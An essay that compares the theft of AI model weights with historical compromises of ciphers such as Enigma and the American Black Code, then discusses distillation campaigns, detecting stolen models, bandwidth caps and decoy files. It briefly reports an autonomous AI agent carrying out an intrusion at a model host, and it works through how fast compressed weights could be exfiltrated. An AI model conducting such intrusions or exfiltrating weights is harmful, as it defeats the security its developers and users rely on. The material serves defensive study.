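# Recovering from stolen AI model weights: lessons from the history of compromised codes and ciphers

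## What is lost when a cipher or a model is stolen

Governments and armed forces have protected their messages with codes and ciphers for centuries, and have regularly lost them to spies, bribed clerks and boarding parties who seized codebooks before the crew could sink them. In cryptography, a compromise is the known or presumed exposure of secret material to someone not entitled to it. Signal services developed routines for withdrawing the exposed material, issuing replacements and trying to work out what the enemy had read. Artificial intelligence companies now guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but they have far less experience of dealing with a loss. How much they can use of the older experience depends on what a thief gains by stealing a cipher and by stealing a model.

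### Ciphers, keys and codebooks

A cipher scrambles a message letter by letter, or nowadays bit by bit, according to a rule. Part of the rule is changeable. That part is the key, and the same cipher with a different key produces a different scrambling. A cipher machine carries out the rule for the operator. In the German Enigma, the best known of these machines, each keypress sent a current through a plugboard and a set of rotating wired wheels and lit a lamp under the enciphered letter. Before starting, the operator set the key by choosing the wheels and their order, turning them to a starting position and connecting pairs of letters on the plugboard. With three wheels out of a stock of five and ten plugboard cables, the possible settings come to

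60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

Here 60 is the number of wheel orders, 17,576 (26³) is the number of starting positions, and the long figure is the number of ways to pair off twenty of the 26 letters. The total excludes the settings of the rings on the wheels. Although the total is large, one setting fits on a single line of paper.

Sender and receiver needed the same setting, so headquarters printed key lists, which gave each day's keys for a set period, and distributed them in advance. A key's cryptoperiod is the time it stays in use. Supersession is the replacement of keys or codebooks with a new edition, either on schedule or in an emergency.

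A codebook is a dictionary that assigns a group of letters or digits to each word, place name or stock phrase, rather than to each letter. Many services then enciphered the groups with a changing key, so that a lost book did not by itself expose the messages. A codebook falls between a machine and a key. Its owner can replace it, as with a key, but a large one had tens of thousands of entries, and somebody had to compile the new edition, print it and carry it to every ship or embassy on the network.

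In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published a list of requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The requirement now called Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This matters because an army has to give its apparatus and manuals to many people, and some of that material will eventually reach the enemy. Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they liked. Together, the two requirements put all the secrecy into the one component that the owner can easily replace.

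### What model weights are

A large language model works by carrying out a very long calculation. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of weights in a fixed order of steps called the architecture, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of a word. Training finds the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions fit an enormous body of text and, later, until the answers meet the developer's standards.

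*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI (the most capable models of their time), describes a finished model's weights as effectively a single computer file, and treats obtaining that file as equivalent to training the model. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, just as a spy can photograph a key list and leave it in the safe. Security specialists call copying data out of its owner's systems without permission exfiltration. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which gives some protection because a transfer that large is easier to notice than a stolen document.

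According to a study of weight security by the US research organisation RAND (2024), a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from their structure. Running a model is also far less expensive than training one. The study reports training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These figures are two years old, but the gap between them matters more than the exact amounts. A model of that size needs a cluster of specialised chips, which rules out a casual thief but is little obstacle to a state or a large company.

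A developer has much less control over a stolen copy of a model than over one running on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of the remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves. A stolen copy includes these safeguards, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries, found such safeguards much easier to remove from a model whose weights can be downloaded than from one that users reach only through its developer. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, except that a thief lacks a legitimate developer's legal and commercial reasons for caution.

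### A secret that the owner cannot change

When written as formulas, a model's weights look like a cipher's key. A cipher can be written as *c* = *E*(*k*, *m*), where the method *E* turns a message *m* into a ciphertext *c* under the key *k*. A model can be written as *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*), where the architecture *f* turns a prompt *x* into an answer *y* using the weights *w*. In both formulas, a secret set of numbers goes into a procedure that outsiders may well know.

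A key, however, is easier to replace than a model's weights. One randomly chosen key is generally as good as another, so replacing *k* takes little more than picking a number and getting it safely to the other party. But almost every possible *w* produces gibberish, and the money spent on training goes to finding one that works.

A key is valuable to a thief only because other people's messages depend on it, whereas a model's weights are valuable for what they compute. This deeper difference determines most of what a developer can do after a theft. Once correspondents change keys, the thief can still use the old key to read messages recorded while it was in use, but not new ones. Stolen weights compute the same answers on the thief's machines whatever the owner does. Even if the owner trains a successor, withdraws the old model from sale and changes every password, the copy will still write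 code or answer chemistry questions as well as it did on the day of the theft.

Developers who publish weights on purpose have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down a published model, which stops some casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The developer also cannot make people who have those copies install a fix.

A stolen model keeps its abilities but loses its lead as other developers catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is right, a thief who wanted a commercial or military edge over everyone else would lose most of it within about a year. But the model would remain just as useful to a thief who wanted it for a particular harmful task.

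### Matching the losses

Cryptographic losses and losses at an AI developer both come in several kinds. The analogies below pair them by what each loss gives the thief, and each analogy fails in some respect.

| Cryptographic loss | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Credential, such as a password or access token | An old key still opens recorded messages. A cancelled credential opens nothing, but the intruder keeps whatever it has already unlocked. |
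| Cipher machine | Model weights | A captured machine needs the current key before it reads anything. Weights need only computing power and the architecture. |
| Codebook | Training methods | A new codebook makes the old one useless for new messages. A training method goes on working for anyone who knows it. |
| Recorded traffic | User logs | Recorded traffic is unreadable without the key or a successful attack on the cipher. Logs may be plain text. |

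A stolen credential is the closest match to a stolen cipher key. A developer who learns that an access token has been stolen can revoke it, or declare it invalid, and every server that checks tokens will then refuse it. Changing a cipher's key similarly makes the stolen key useless for reading later messages.

Comparing stolen weights to a captured cipher machine understates the developer's loss. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a well-designed cipher stays secure after its machine is captured, because the captor still lacks the key. Model weights can be used without any such key. Encrypting the file helps only as long as the thief neither obtains the decryption key nor copies the weights from a computer that has already decrypted them for use.

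Training methods are in some respects harder to guard than weights. RAND gives two reasons why this is true of a model's architecture, and both apply to many training methods: an engineer can memorize the information, and many more employees need to know it. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI trade secrets, in a case that involved documents but no model. A thief who gets only the methods must still pay for computing power and gather the data. But the methods help with the next model as well as the present one, while stolen weights help with the next one only indirectly.

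User logs resemble recorded traffic in that their loss mainly hurts the people who wrote them. After a breach at a supplier, the workplace software company Notion told customers in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. It advised anyone affected to replace any passwords or other credentials they had pasted into a chat. Exposed logs can give away credentials for other systems, much as a careless message in a broken cipher could give away the settings of a sound one.

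### Distillation and stolen access

News reports often use "theft" for two practices that do not involve taking the weights. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a rival does it in violation of their terms of use. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) also calls such attacks "model extraction", which is misleading if it suggests that anybody extracts the weights.

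The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have drawn billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies sent requests through the developers' own programming interfaces, through cloud providers and resellers that obscure who is asking, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies used some prompts to try to extract the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before answering.

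The Chinese embassy rejected the charges as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The same article notes that the agencies described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness" but did not allege that Beijing directed them. Some dates in the advisory also conflict. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 first appeared. Later versions of the DeepSeek models may explain part of this discrepancy. The broader charge has other support, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation earlier in the year, as reported in Axios' *U.S.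 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation gives a rival a different model, with its own weights, that imitates the original more or less well. The rival can improve the imitation only while the developer, knowingly or not, keeps answering its queries. This matters for recovery because it gives the developer a way to respond. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing intelligence between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to altering answers because every false alarm means an ordinary customer gets worse answers without knowing it. No such measures exist against someone who runs the stolen weights on their own machines.

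Distilling a model from its answers has a parallel in cryptography. In 1940 US Army codebreakers reconstructed Japan's Purple cipher machine from intercepted messages, without ever seeing one. Because they hadn't stolen a machine, Japan had no loss to alert it. But the codebreakers could use only the messages they intercepted, whereas a distiller can choose what to ask the model.

The term "model theft" is also used loosely for unauthorised use of a model that stays on its host's servers. In an attack known as "LLMjacking", criminals steal a paying customer's access tokens and resell the access through illicit gateways, and the customer gets the bill. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, relates a November 2026 warning from Google's threat intelligence staff and the security firm Mandiant that such attacks are growing fast, and that some companies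 have run up more than $100,000 in abnormal charges in a day. The old remedy works almost perfectly here, because the criminals have nothing left to sell once the provider cancels the token. The exception is a buyer who has used the access to collect training data, and who still has the model's answers after the token is cancelled.

### Whether anyone has stolen a model

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and arguably a second. Its examples were Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true if theft means breaking in and taking the file, because both leaks began with copies the developers had shared.

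Two companies that host AI models disclosed breaches in 2026. Hugging Face runs the main public library of downloadable models, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that reached internal datasets and several credentials. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. In November, Fireworks AI disclosed a breach that affected model weights, according to Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) and 杨, who adds that the weights were unfinished and belonged to a few customers. This is the closest thing to a documented theft so far, although unlawful access to a file does not prove that the intruder took a complete, working copy.

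As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its flagship models. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer can disclose only a theft it has noticed, and a state that had obtained a rival's model would have every reason to keep quiet about it.

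## Why the owners of broken ciphers often failed to notice

Polish codebreakers began reading messages in Enigma, Germany's main military cipher, years before the Second World War, and Germany never established that the cipher had been broken. In July 1939 the Poles explained their methods to the British, whose codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park read Enigma traffic from 1940 until the German surrender. The Germans repeatedly investigated the cipher's security, and some of their investigators came close to the truth. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's once top-secret history, which the US National Security Agency released in 2007, traces these inquiries through captured records and the postwar interrogations of German codebreakers.

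### Polish decrypts in German hands

In late 1939 German cryptanalysts found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers. Three apparently came from a German cruiser that had sailed in Spanish waters in 1937. Other papers showed that the Warsaw codebreaking bureau had an extraordinarily secret section and paid two mathematics students unusually well. Captured Polish officers confirmed that the bureau had broken the Enigma, and the Germans learned the project's name, Wicher. But the officers who talked were too senior to know how the method worked, and the Germans never questioned the young mathematicians who understood it.

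The German cryptographers re-examined the machine and found a weakness. For each message, the operator chose a three-letter starting position for the rotors. To tell the receiver this position, he enciphered the three letters twice and sent the six enciphered letters at the head of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore always stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. With enough messages from one day, a codebreaker could use this regularity to work out the key.

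The investigators thought such an attack would take either a special machine or a very long run on Hollerith equipment, the punched-card sorters of the time, and they doubted the Poles had managed it. The Poles had built such a machine, the *bomba*. The Germans preferred to believe that careless operators had sent several messages on the same setting, which lets a codebreaker compare the messages without solving the machine. As a precaution, they stopped the double encipherment in 1940, and raised the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten.

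After France fell, the Germans searched French files for signs of French success against the Enigma. They found none, but they did find proof of treason. A man inside the German armed forces high command had sold the French keys to a different German cipher in the early 1930s.

In 1943, General Fellgiebel, the army's chief signals officer, ordered new interrogations about whether the Poles had broken Enigma. Two Polish officers in a Hamburg prison camp confirmed that their bureau had read the army's Enigma for several years before the war. They remembered that a sudden German change had stopped them, but could not say when. Their interrogator, the mathematician Pietsch, "did not bother to get details of the Polish method", in Meyer's words. The Germans concluded that the Poles had once read some Enigma traffic and that there was no current threat. The 1940 change had indeed ended the old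 attack, but the Germans had no grounds for assuming that nobody had since found another.

### Radar, treason and the U-boats

The German navy ran its own inquiries. In August 1941 the British captured a submarine, U-570, and Erhard Maertens, the admiral in charge of naval communications, had to judge what they had gained. He conceded that they could read current messages if the crew had both failed to destroy the key lists and given away a secret codeword, but he thought this unlikely. A month later the British read a radio message in which a U-boat named a meeting place in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands. Four days after the message was sent, a British submarine attacked the U-boats there. The attack went badly, and Maertens argued that the British would hardly have bungled such a good chance if they had known of it in advance.

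By early 1943 convoys were steering around the waiting U-boats so often that Admiral Dönitz, the navy's commander, asked again whether the cipher was secure. Maertens blamed radar. He had some reason to, because the Germans had just recovered a new type of radar set, whose signals U-boats could not detect, from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam.

The evidence grew much stronger in August 1943. According to Meyer, the navy reviewed its meetings at sea and found that, from 3 August, Allied forces had turned up at every rendezvous for several days, which had not happened before. That month the Abwehr, German military intelligence, also passed on a warning from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading the orders sent to U-boats. The Abwehr considered this agent its best source in Washington. The U-boat command logged the warning but did little about it, according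 to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007). The naval high command treated a broken cipher as only a "tentative" possibility and continued to blame radar and treason.

Radar was a poor explanation for how aircraft found the U-boat rendezvous. It helps an aircraft find a submarine within range, but the aircraft must first be sent to the right part of the ocean. Another favourite explanation was direction finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places. It could show where a U-boat had been when it last transmitted, but not where two boats had agreed to meet the following week.

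In March 1944 the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker *Brake* at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean, without any cover to explain how they had found them. This set off what Meyer calls a cipher crisis. The German navy began giving U-boats individual settings and conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943. But it still held that they could have done so only with captured or betrayed key material.

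Later that year the navy finally asked someone to attack the machine as an enemy would. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, write that Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein began work in July 1944 with no knowledge of the Enigma and a dozen staff, soon reduced to two capable people. Within six months he had a method that required a crib, a correctly guessed piece of the message's text, of 25 letters (Meyer gives 50). The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), an official study based on captured documents and interrogations, gives his calculations for the three-rotor machine. An enemy would have needed a catalogue of 70,000 punched cards, which it could have made at the start of the war and used throughout. Ten sorting machines could then have tested a crib in about a day. The navy ordered changes to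 the rotors, but too late to make a difference.

### Repairs for the wrong problem

The 1940 change to the message settings was meant to stop codebreaking, and it did defeat the main Polish method. Bletchley Park then turned to cribs, which were guesses at part of a message's text. Its electromechanical machines, the bombes, searched for rotor positions at which the guessed text could fit the intercepted letters. Going from six plugboard pairs to ten multiplied the number of possible pairings by about 1,500. But a bombe followed the consequences of a guess about one letter's pairing and rejected a rotor position when every such guess led to a contradiction, so it did not have to try the pairings one at a time. The extra cables therefore gave far less protection than one would expect from the number of pairings.

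Most of the navy's later repairs guarded against stolen keys. In the codeword procedure, an officer on each U-boat memorised a word and used it to alter the settings on the printed key list, so a captured list was useless without the word. The procedure did not stop a codebreaker who worked out the day's settings from the messages, because he recovered the altered settings directly.

The fourth rotor, introduced on U-boats in February 1942, hurt Allied codebreaking much more. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes it as the most important change to the naval machine. It kept Bletchley out of the U-boat traffic until December. But it only gave the bombes more positions to search. The same method of attack still worked, and by late March 1943 Bletchley was reading the traffic with little interruption.

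Splitting the traffic among more keys also helped somewhat, because it limited what the Allies could learn from one captured list and left codebreakers with fewer messages on each key. However, German units often sent the same message word for word on several networks, so a solution on one supplied the crib for another. Ratcliff reports that by 1945 Bletchley had defeated more than 200 separate networks, many of them only irregularly. In mid-November 1944 it was breaking 77% of air force traffic but only 18% of army traffic. The individual U-boat keys, which came into wide use around the end of 1944, held up best, and the Allies broke them only for brief periods. If the navy had introduced these keys two years earlier, they might have changed the U-boat war, even though the navy had the wrong theory of the leak.

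The Germans could also have built better machines. In an Enigma, a notch on one rotor made the next one move, and because the notches were fixed, the movement was predictable. A new rotor, the *Lückenfüllerwalze*, had notches that the user could reset. The Army Security Agency judged that if the Germans had installed this rotor in large numbers, it would probably have stopped the Allies from reading the Enigma after 1942. Meyer found that a factory was ready to make it in February 1943, but the authorities put off the decision because they still considered the Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

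German cryptographers acted quickly when they knew that the enemy had captured keys or machines. After the British took army Enigma keys in North Africa in November 1942, the Germans stopped sending the routine messages that had been supplying cribs, which set Bletchley back for some time. When they lost one of the teleprinter cipher machines the British called Sturgeon, they banned the use of that type for secret material. Bletchley was also reading another teleprinter cipher, Tunny, in great volume without having seen the machine. The Germans had no such worries about Tunny, because the Allies did not capture one until after the surrender.

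### Investigators kept from the evidence

Several German offices each had only part of the evidence that Enigma had been broken. The captured Polish documents went to an army captain named Kempe, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, head of codebreaking at the armed forces high command. Kempe told Fenner that "it was clear the ENIGMA had been broken" but never let him see the papers. As far as Meyer could establish, the navy did not know about the Polish decrypts when it investigated its U-boat losses, and the armed forces high command did not know about the agent's report from Washington. Hitler had ordered in 1940 that secrets be shared only with those who needed them, and Meyer blames that order for keeping this information from people who needed it.

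Germany had six major cryptologic organisations, which cooperated little with one another. Late in the war the authorities tried to coordinate them, but departmental jealousies hindered this, according to *German Cryptologic Effort*, an article from the US National Security Agency.

Some of the people judging whether the Enigma was secure also had a stake in it. Fenner had helped develop its plugboard, and even after the war he would not accept as fact that the Poles had broken the Enigma. Maertens ran the communications service whose cipher he was investigating. Neither man was necessarily dishonest. Someone who has spent years making a machine secure knows the reasons an attack should fail, and may give them more weight than an outsider would.

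The cryptanalysts who might have been more sceptical had no real German messages to test. Walter Fricke, a mathematician at the armed forces high command, told Allied interrogators that he and his colleagues had wanted to attack German traffic as they did foreign traffic, but the army never gave them any. They assessed the Enigma as the manual said operators should use it, and did not see the stock phrases and lazy habits from which Bletchley got its cribs. When they warned in 1942 that the army's hand ciphers were all solvable, the signals staff replied that "Germany had won all her battles so far, using these systems."

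Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a study of the surviving naval investigations, concluded that the investigators used flawed methods and dismissed fairly obvious signs. The Army Security Agency stated in 1946 that the Germans had received no hint, through agents or otherwise, that the Allies had solved their high-grade systems. That can't be right, given the report from Washington. Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew. They forbade users to send secret orders by Enigma, and they used couriers to plan the Ardennes offensive of 1944. But their long delay over the new rotor and their continued trust in Tunny fit better with strong suspicion than with knowledge. They seem to have believed that the Allies were somehow getting their messages, and to have looked for explanations other than mathematical codebreaking.

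Other countries were little better at noticing. German codebreakers read the Royal Navy's Naval Cypher No. 3 for more than a year before the British replaced it, and the US Navy did not notice for about 17 years that the Walker spy ring was selling its keys to the Soviet Union.

### Weighing a suspicious sign

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how the August 1943 rendezvous should have affected a doubtful officer. All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose he starts with a 5% belief that the enemy is reading the cipher. Suppose also that enemy forces would appear at every rendezvous with probability 0.9 if they were reading it, and with probability 0.05 if they were not. Then

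P(read | sign) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 49%

After this single observation, he goes from near-confidence in the cipher to even odds that it is broken, because the sign is 18 times as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher as it is otherwise.

The result depends heavily on the other two inputs, and the German investigators had reasons to get both wrong. An officer who believes the Enigma is practically unbreakable might start at 0.1%. The same evidence raises his estimate only to 1.8%, so he can dismiss the possibility of a break in good conscience. If he starts at 5% but believes there is a 50% chance that radar alone would bring the enemy to every rendezvous, he ends at about 9%. That belief would have seemed sensible, because the Allies really were using radar to sink U-boats. The mistake was to treat radar and codebreaking as competing explanations,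 when the Allies had both.

A second sign can make a break seem much more likely if someone combines it with the first. If the agent's report was as strong as the rendezvous evidence, and independent of it, the officer's estimate that the cipher was broken would rise from 49% to about 94%. The Polish decrypts should also have raised his starting estimate. But different offices held the evidence, so the investigators in each inquiry began with nearly the original confidence in the machine and found their own piece of evidence too weak.

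An investigator can also look for evidence that the innocent explanation can't account for. The navy could have sent an Enigma message arranging a rendezvous at an empty spot and then watched from a distance. Radar and direction finding would have given the enemy no reason to go there, so if an aircraft arrived, the enemy had either broken the cipher or got the message through a leak. Controlling who knew about the message would have helped the navy tell which.

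Even if the Germans had put the probability of a leak at 49%, replacing the Enigma would have been a hard decision, because the armed forces had some 30,000 machines. The usual rule is to replace a cipher if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a leak, *L* is the harm that replacement would prevent and *C* is the cost of replacement. By that rule, an owner should sometimes replace a cipher that is probably sound. The German inquiries mostly asked whether anyone had proved the cipher broken, which requires much stronger evidence.

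### How the Allies hid what they knew

The Allies also worked to mislead the German investigators. They often attributed Ultra, their intelligence from high-grade German ciphers, to a fictitious secret agent in the German commands, code-named "Boniface". Ratcliff writes that commanders could act on Ultra only if they had a second source that could serve as a cover story, such as a prisoner's statement or a direction-finding fix. Before attacking a convoy or U-boat they had located through Enigma, the Allies would send an aircraft to be seen "finding" it. German crews then reported the aircraft, which gave the investigators in Berlin another case they could attribute to air reconnaissance or radar.

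The Allies missed some opportunities because of the rule, and they didn't always keep to it. The rendezvous attacks of 1943 and 1944 caused so much alarm in Germany because the cover was thin or missing. Meyer gives a different reason why the break into Tunny stayed secret. Tunny messages took about a week to decipher, so the Allies seldom used them to attack particular ships or units. They deciphered some two million characters in a good month and used them to learn about German strategy, which left nothing at sea for the Germans to investigate.

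The concealment continued long after the war, and the British government did not acknowledge Ultra until 1974. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly, because they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. He added that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it was reading.

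### The leak in Cairo

The British discovered one serious leak within months by reading German messages. In 1941 an Italian intelligence unit specialising in entering embassies copied the US military attachés' codebook at the American embassy in Rome. The Americans called it Military Intelligence Code No. 11, or the Black Code, after the colour of its binding. Colonel Bonner Fellers, the attaché in Cairo, had excellent access to the British command there and used the code to radio detailed reports of what he learned to Washington.

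From December 1941 the Germans read Fellers's reports and passed the contents to Field Marshal Rommel in North Africa, who called Fellers his "good source". Chris Intel Corner (2015), a blog on the history of codebreaking, explains that Fellers enciphered the code groups with substitution tables. Routine changes to these tables did not stop the Germans, who could work out the new ones because they still had the codebook and his reports followed a standard form. By HistoryNet's count, they read his reports for six months and 11 days.

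Neither Fellers nor Washington noticed anything wrong. But Bletchley Park was reading the German air force's Enigma, and in the spring of 1942 it found intelligence from a "particularly reliable source" who knew the plans of the British command in Cairo. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* describes how Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old at Bletchley, was assigned to find the source. In June the British told Washington that the Germans were reading an American code. Fellers changed to a new system on 29 June, according to Station HYPO's *Italy Once Stole Secret American Intelligence Codes* (2026), and the leak stopped. Meyer adds that the Americans gave the attaché a cipher machine.

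Storey had a great advantage over Maertens. Maertens had to infer a leak from the enemy's actions, which always had several possible explanations, while Storey could see the stolen information in the thief's possession and only had to work out where it came from. The British army had a similar advantage in 1942, when it captured a German radio interception company in North Africa, learned what the unit had been reading and changed its systems. Germany also made its most useful repair, the 1940 change to the message settings, after finding its own messages in Polish files.

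### Indirect signs of a stolen model

The Enigma record applies to AI developers only by analogy. A developer that suspects someone has copied its weights would probably be closer to Maertens's position than to Storey's, with a few ambiguous signs and an innocent explanation for each. For example, a rival's new model might share some unusual abilities and habits with the developer's model. The rival could have run or retrained stolen weights, but it could also have distilled the developer's model or made the same discoveries independently.

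A developer could easily blame distillation for what was really weight theft, as the German navy blamed radar for losses that codebreaking had helped cause. Distillation is common and well documented, and it would explain much of what the developer saw. But a rival can both distill a model and steal its weights, so a developer who finds distillation should still ask what it doesn't explain, such as a rival's knowledge of an unreleased model that had never answered an outside query.

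A lack of signs would be even less informative than it was in the 1940s. The Allies had to act on Ultra to benefit from it, and some of their actions were visible. A state could use a stolen model for research in its own data centre, and give the owner as little to notice as the breaking of Tunny gave the Germans. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer has a 0.9 probability of seeing no sign in a year if its model has been stolen, and 0.99 if it has not. A year without signs would then reduce a 5% suspicion only to about 4.6%, which is far less reassurance than Bonatz took from the Allies' silence.

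The developer also has to fix the route the thief used. Changing every password after a suspected theft is sensible, but like the navy's codeword procedure, it protects against only one kind of compromise, in this case stolen credentials. It would not stop an employee entitled to use the system, or an intruder who has altered a supplier's software. If the developer takes the absence of further alarms as proof that the new passwords worked, it repeats the German reasoning about the Poles.

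Companies can avoid some of the German organisational mistakes more easily than armies could. A developer could give the inquiry to people who did not design its defences, and let them see the access logs and network records instead of a description of how the system is supposed to work. Those investigators would also need every relevant tip, including any that the legal department or senior management would rather keep to themselves. Sharing this much conflicts with the normal practice of limiting secrets to as few people as possible, which matters here because an employee may be a suspect. A small standing team with access to everything would be a reasonable compromise, if the company chose its members before there was anything to investigate.

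## How a developer can tell that weights have been copied

A developer can discover a theft of weights while the file is leaving its systems, or later, when it finds that someone else has a copy. Its chance of detecting the theft in progress depends largely on the size of the file. To recognise a copy later, the developer has to find traces of its own model in the suspect model's weights or answers.

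### Limits on outgoing data

The time a thief needs to copy a model over a network is

time = size of the weights ÷ unnoticed rate

where the unnoticed rate is the most data the thief can send each second without attracting attention. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the thief can send 10 megabits a second unnoticed. The copy takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. If the thief first compresses the file fourfold, it takes about 2.3 days.

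A developer can make unnoticed copying harder by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its systems monitor for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also reported that setting the limits had usefully forced its staff to find out what data was leaving and why.

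Tight caps on outgoing data are feasible for a chatbot because text takes up so little space. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a day's answers to 100 million users would fill about three terabytes, while the paper's example model, with 1.8 trillion weights, would fill 3.6 terabytes. If each user also received half an hour of generated video, along with speech and images, the outgoing traffic would be nearly 40,000 times as large, and a stolen model would be much easier to hide in it. The paper suggests keeping the language model on separate machines from those that send finished media to users, so that the language model's cap can stay low.

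Developers also move weights on purpose, for example to a new data centre or a cloud partner. Each transfer needs an exception to the cap, and a thief could exploit an exception that is too broad or that nobody remembers to close.

### How much compression helps a thief

Businesses already compress models by a factor of up to about four to run them more cheaply. Thieves could compress them further because they do not need the compressed file to run quickly. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which in their scenario would shorten the transfer from months to days.

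Their evidence for the lower figure is stronger. When they compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold and retrained it briefly, it lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model with 7 billion weights, which they retrained much less, lost 5 points at about fivefold compression and 22 points at about tenfold. The highest figures come from a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not fully test how well that model still worked. A developer setting a cap should nonetheless assume that a thief can do considerably better than fourfold.

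The table applies these figures to the one-terabyte example. The last column is based on an assumed 5% chance, chosen purely for illustration, that the developer notices the transfer on any given day. The chance of noticing it before it ends is then 1 − 0.95ᵀ, where T is the transfer's length in days.

| Compression | Time at 10 megabits a second | Cap that would restore 9.3 days | Chance of noticing in time |
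|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 days | 10 megabits a second | 38% |
| Fourfold | 2.3 days | 2.5 megabits a second | 11% |
| Sixteenfold | 14 hours | 0.6 megabits a second | 3% |
| Hundredfold | 2.2 hours | 0.1 megabits a second | 0.5% |

Brown and colleagues make the same calculation with a daily chance of only 0.1%. Both versions assume that the thief's behavior doesn't affect this chance, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier thief may be easier to spot.

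They also tested two ways of slowing the thief down. Training the model to make its weights harder to compress increased the difficulty by only 3 to 10%. They also tried rearranging the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder. Neither defence seems strong enough for a developer to relax its caps.

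### Decoy files and access logs

A decoy file is one that no employee or program has a legitimate reason to open. The security team gives it a tempting name, such as the name of an unreleased model, puts it where an intruder would look, and sets an alarm to go off when anybody reads it. It works on the same principle as the false rendezvous message the German navy could have used to test Enigma. The file does not have to contain a working model, unlike the deliberately flawed models that a developer might leave for a thief to steal and use.

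Decoy files produce few false alarms, because hardly anyone opens them by accident. But backup programs and virus scanners open every file they can reach, so the team has to exempt them from the alarm. An intruder who takes over one of those programs can read the decoy without setting it off.

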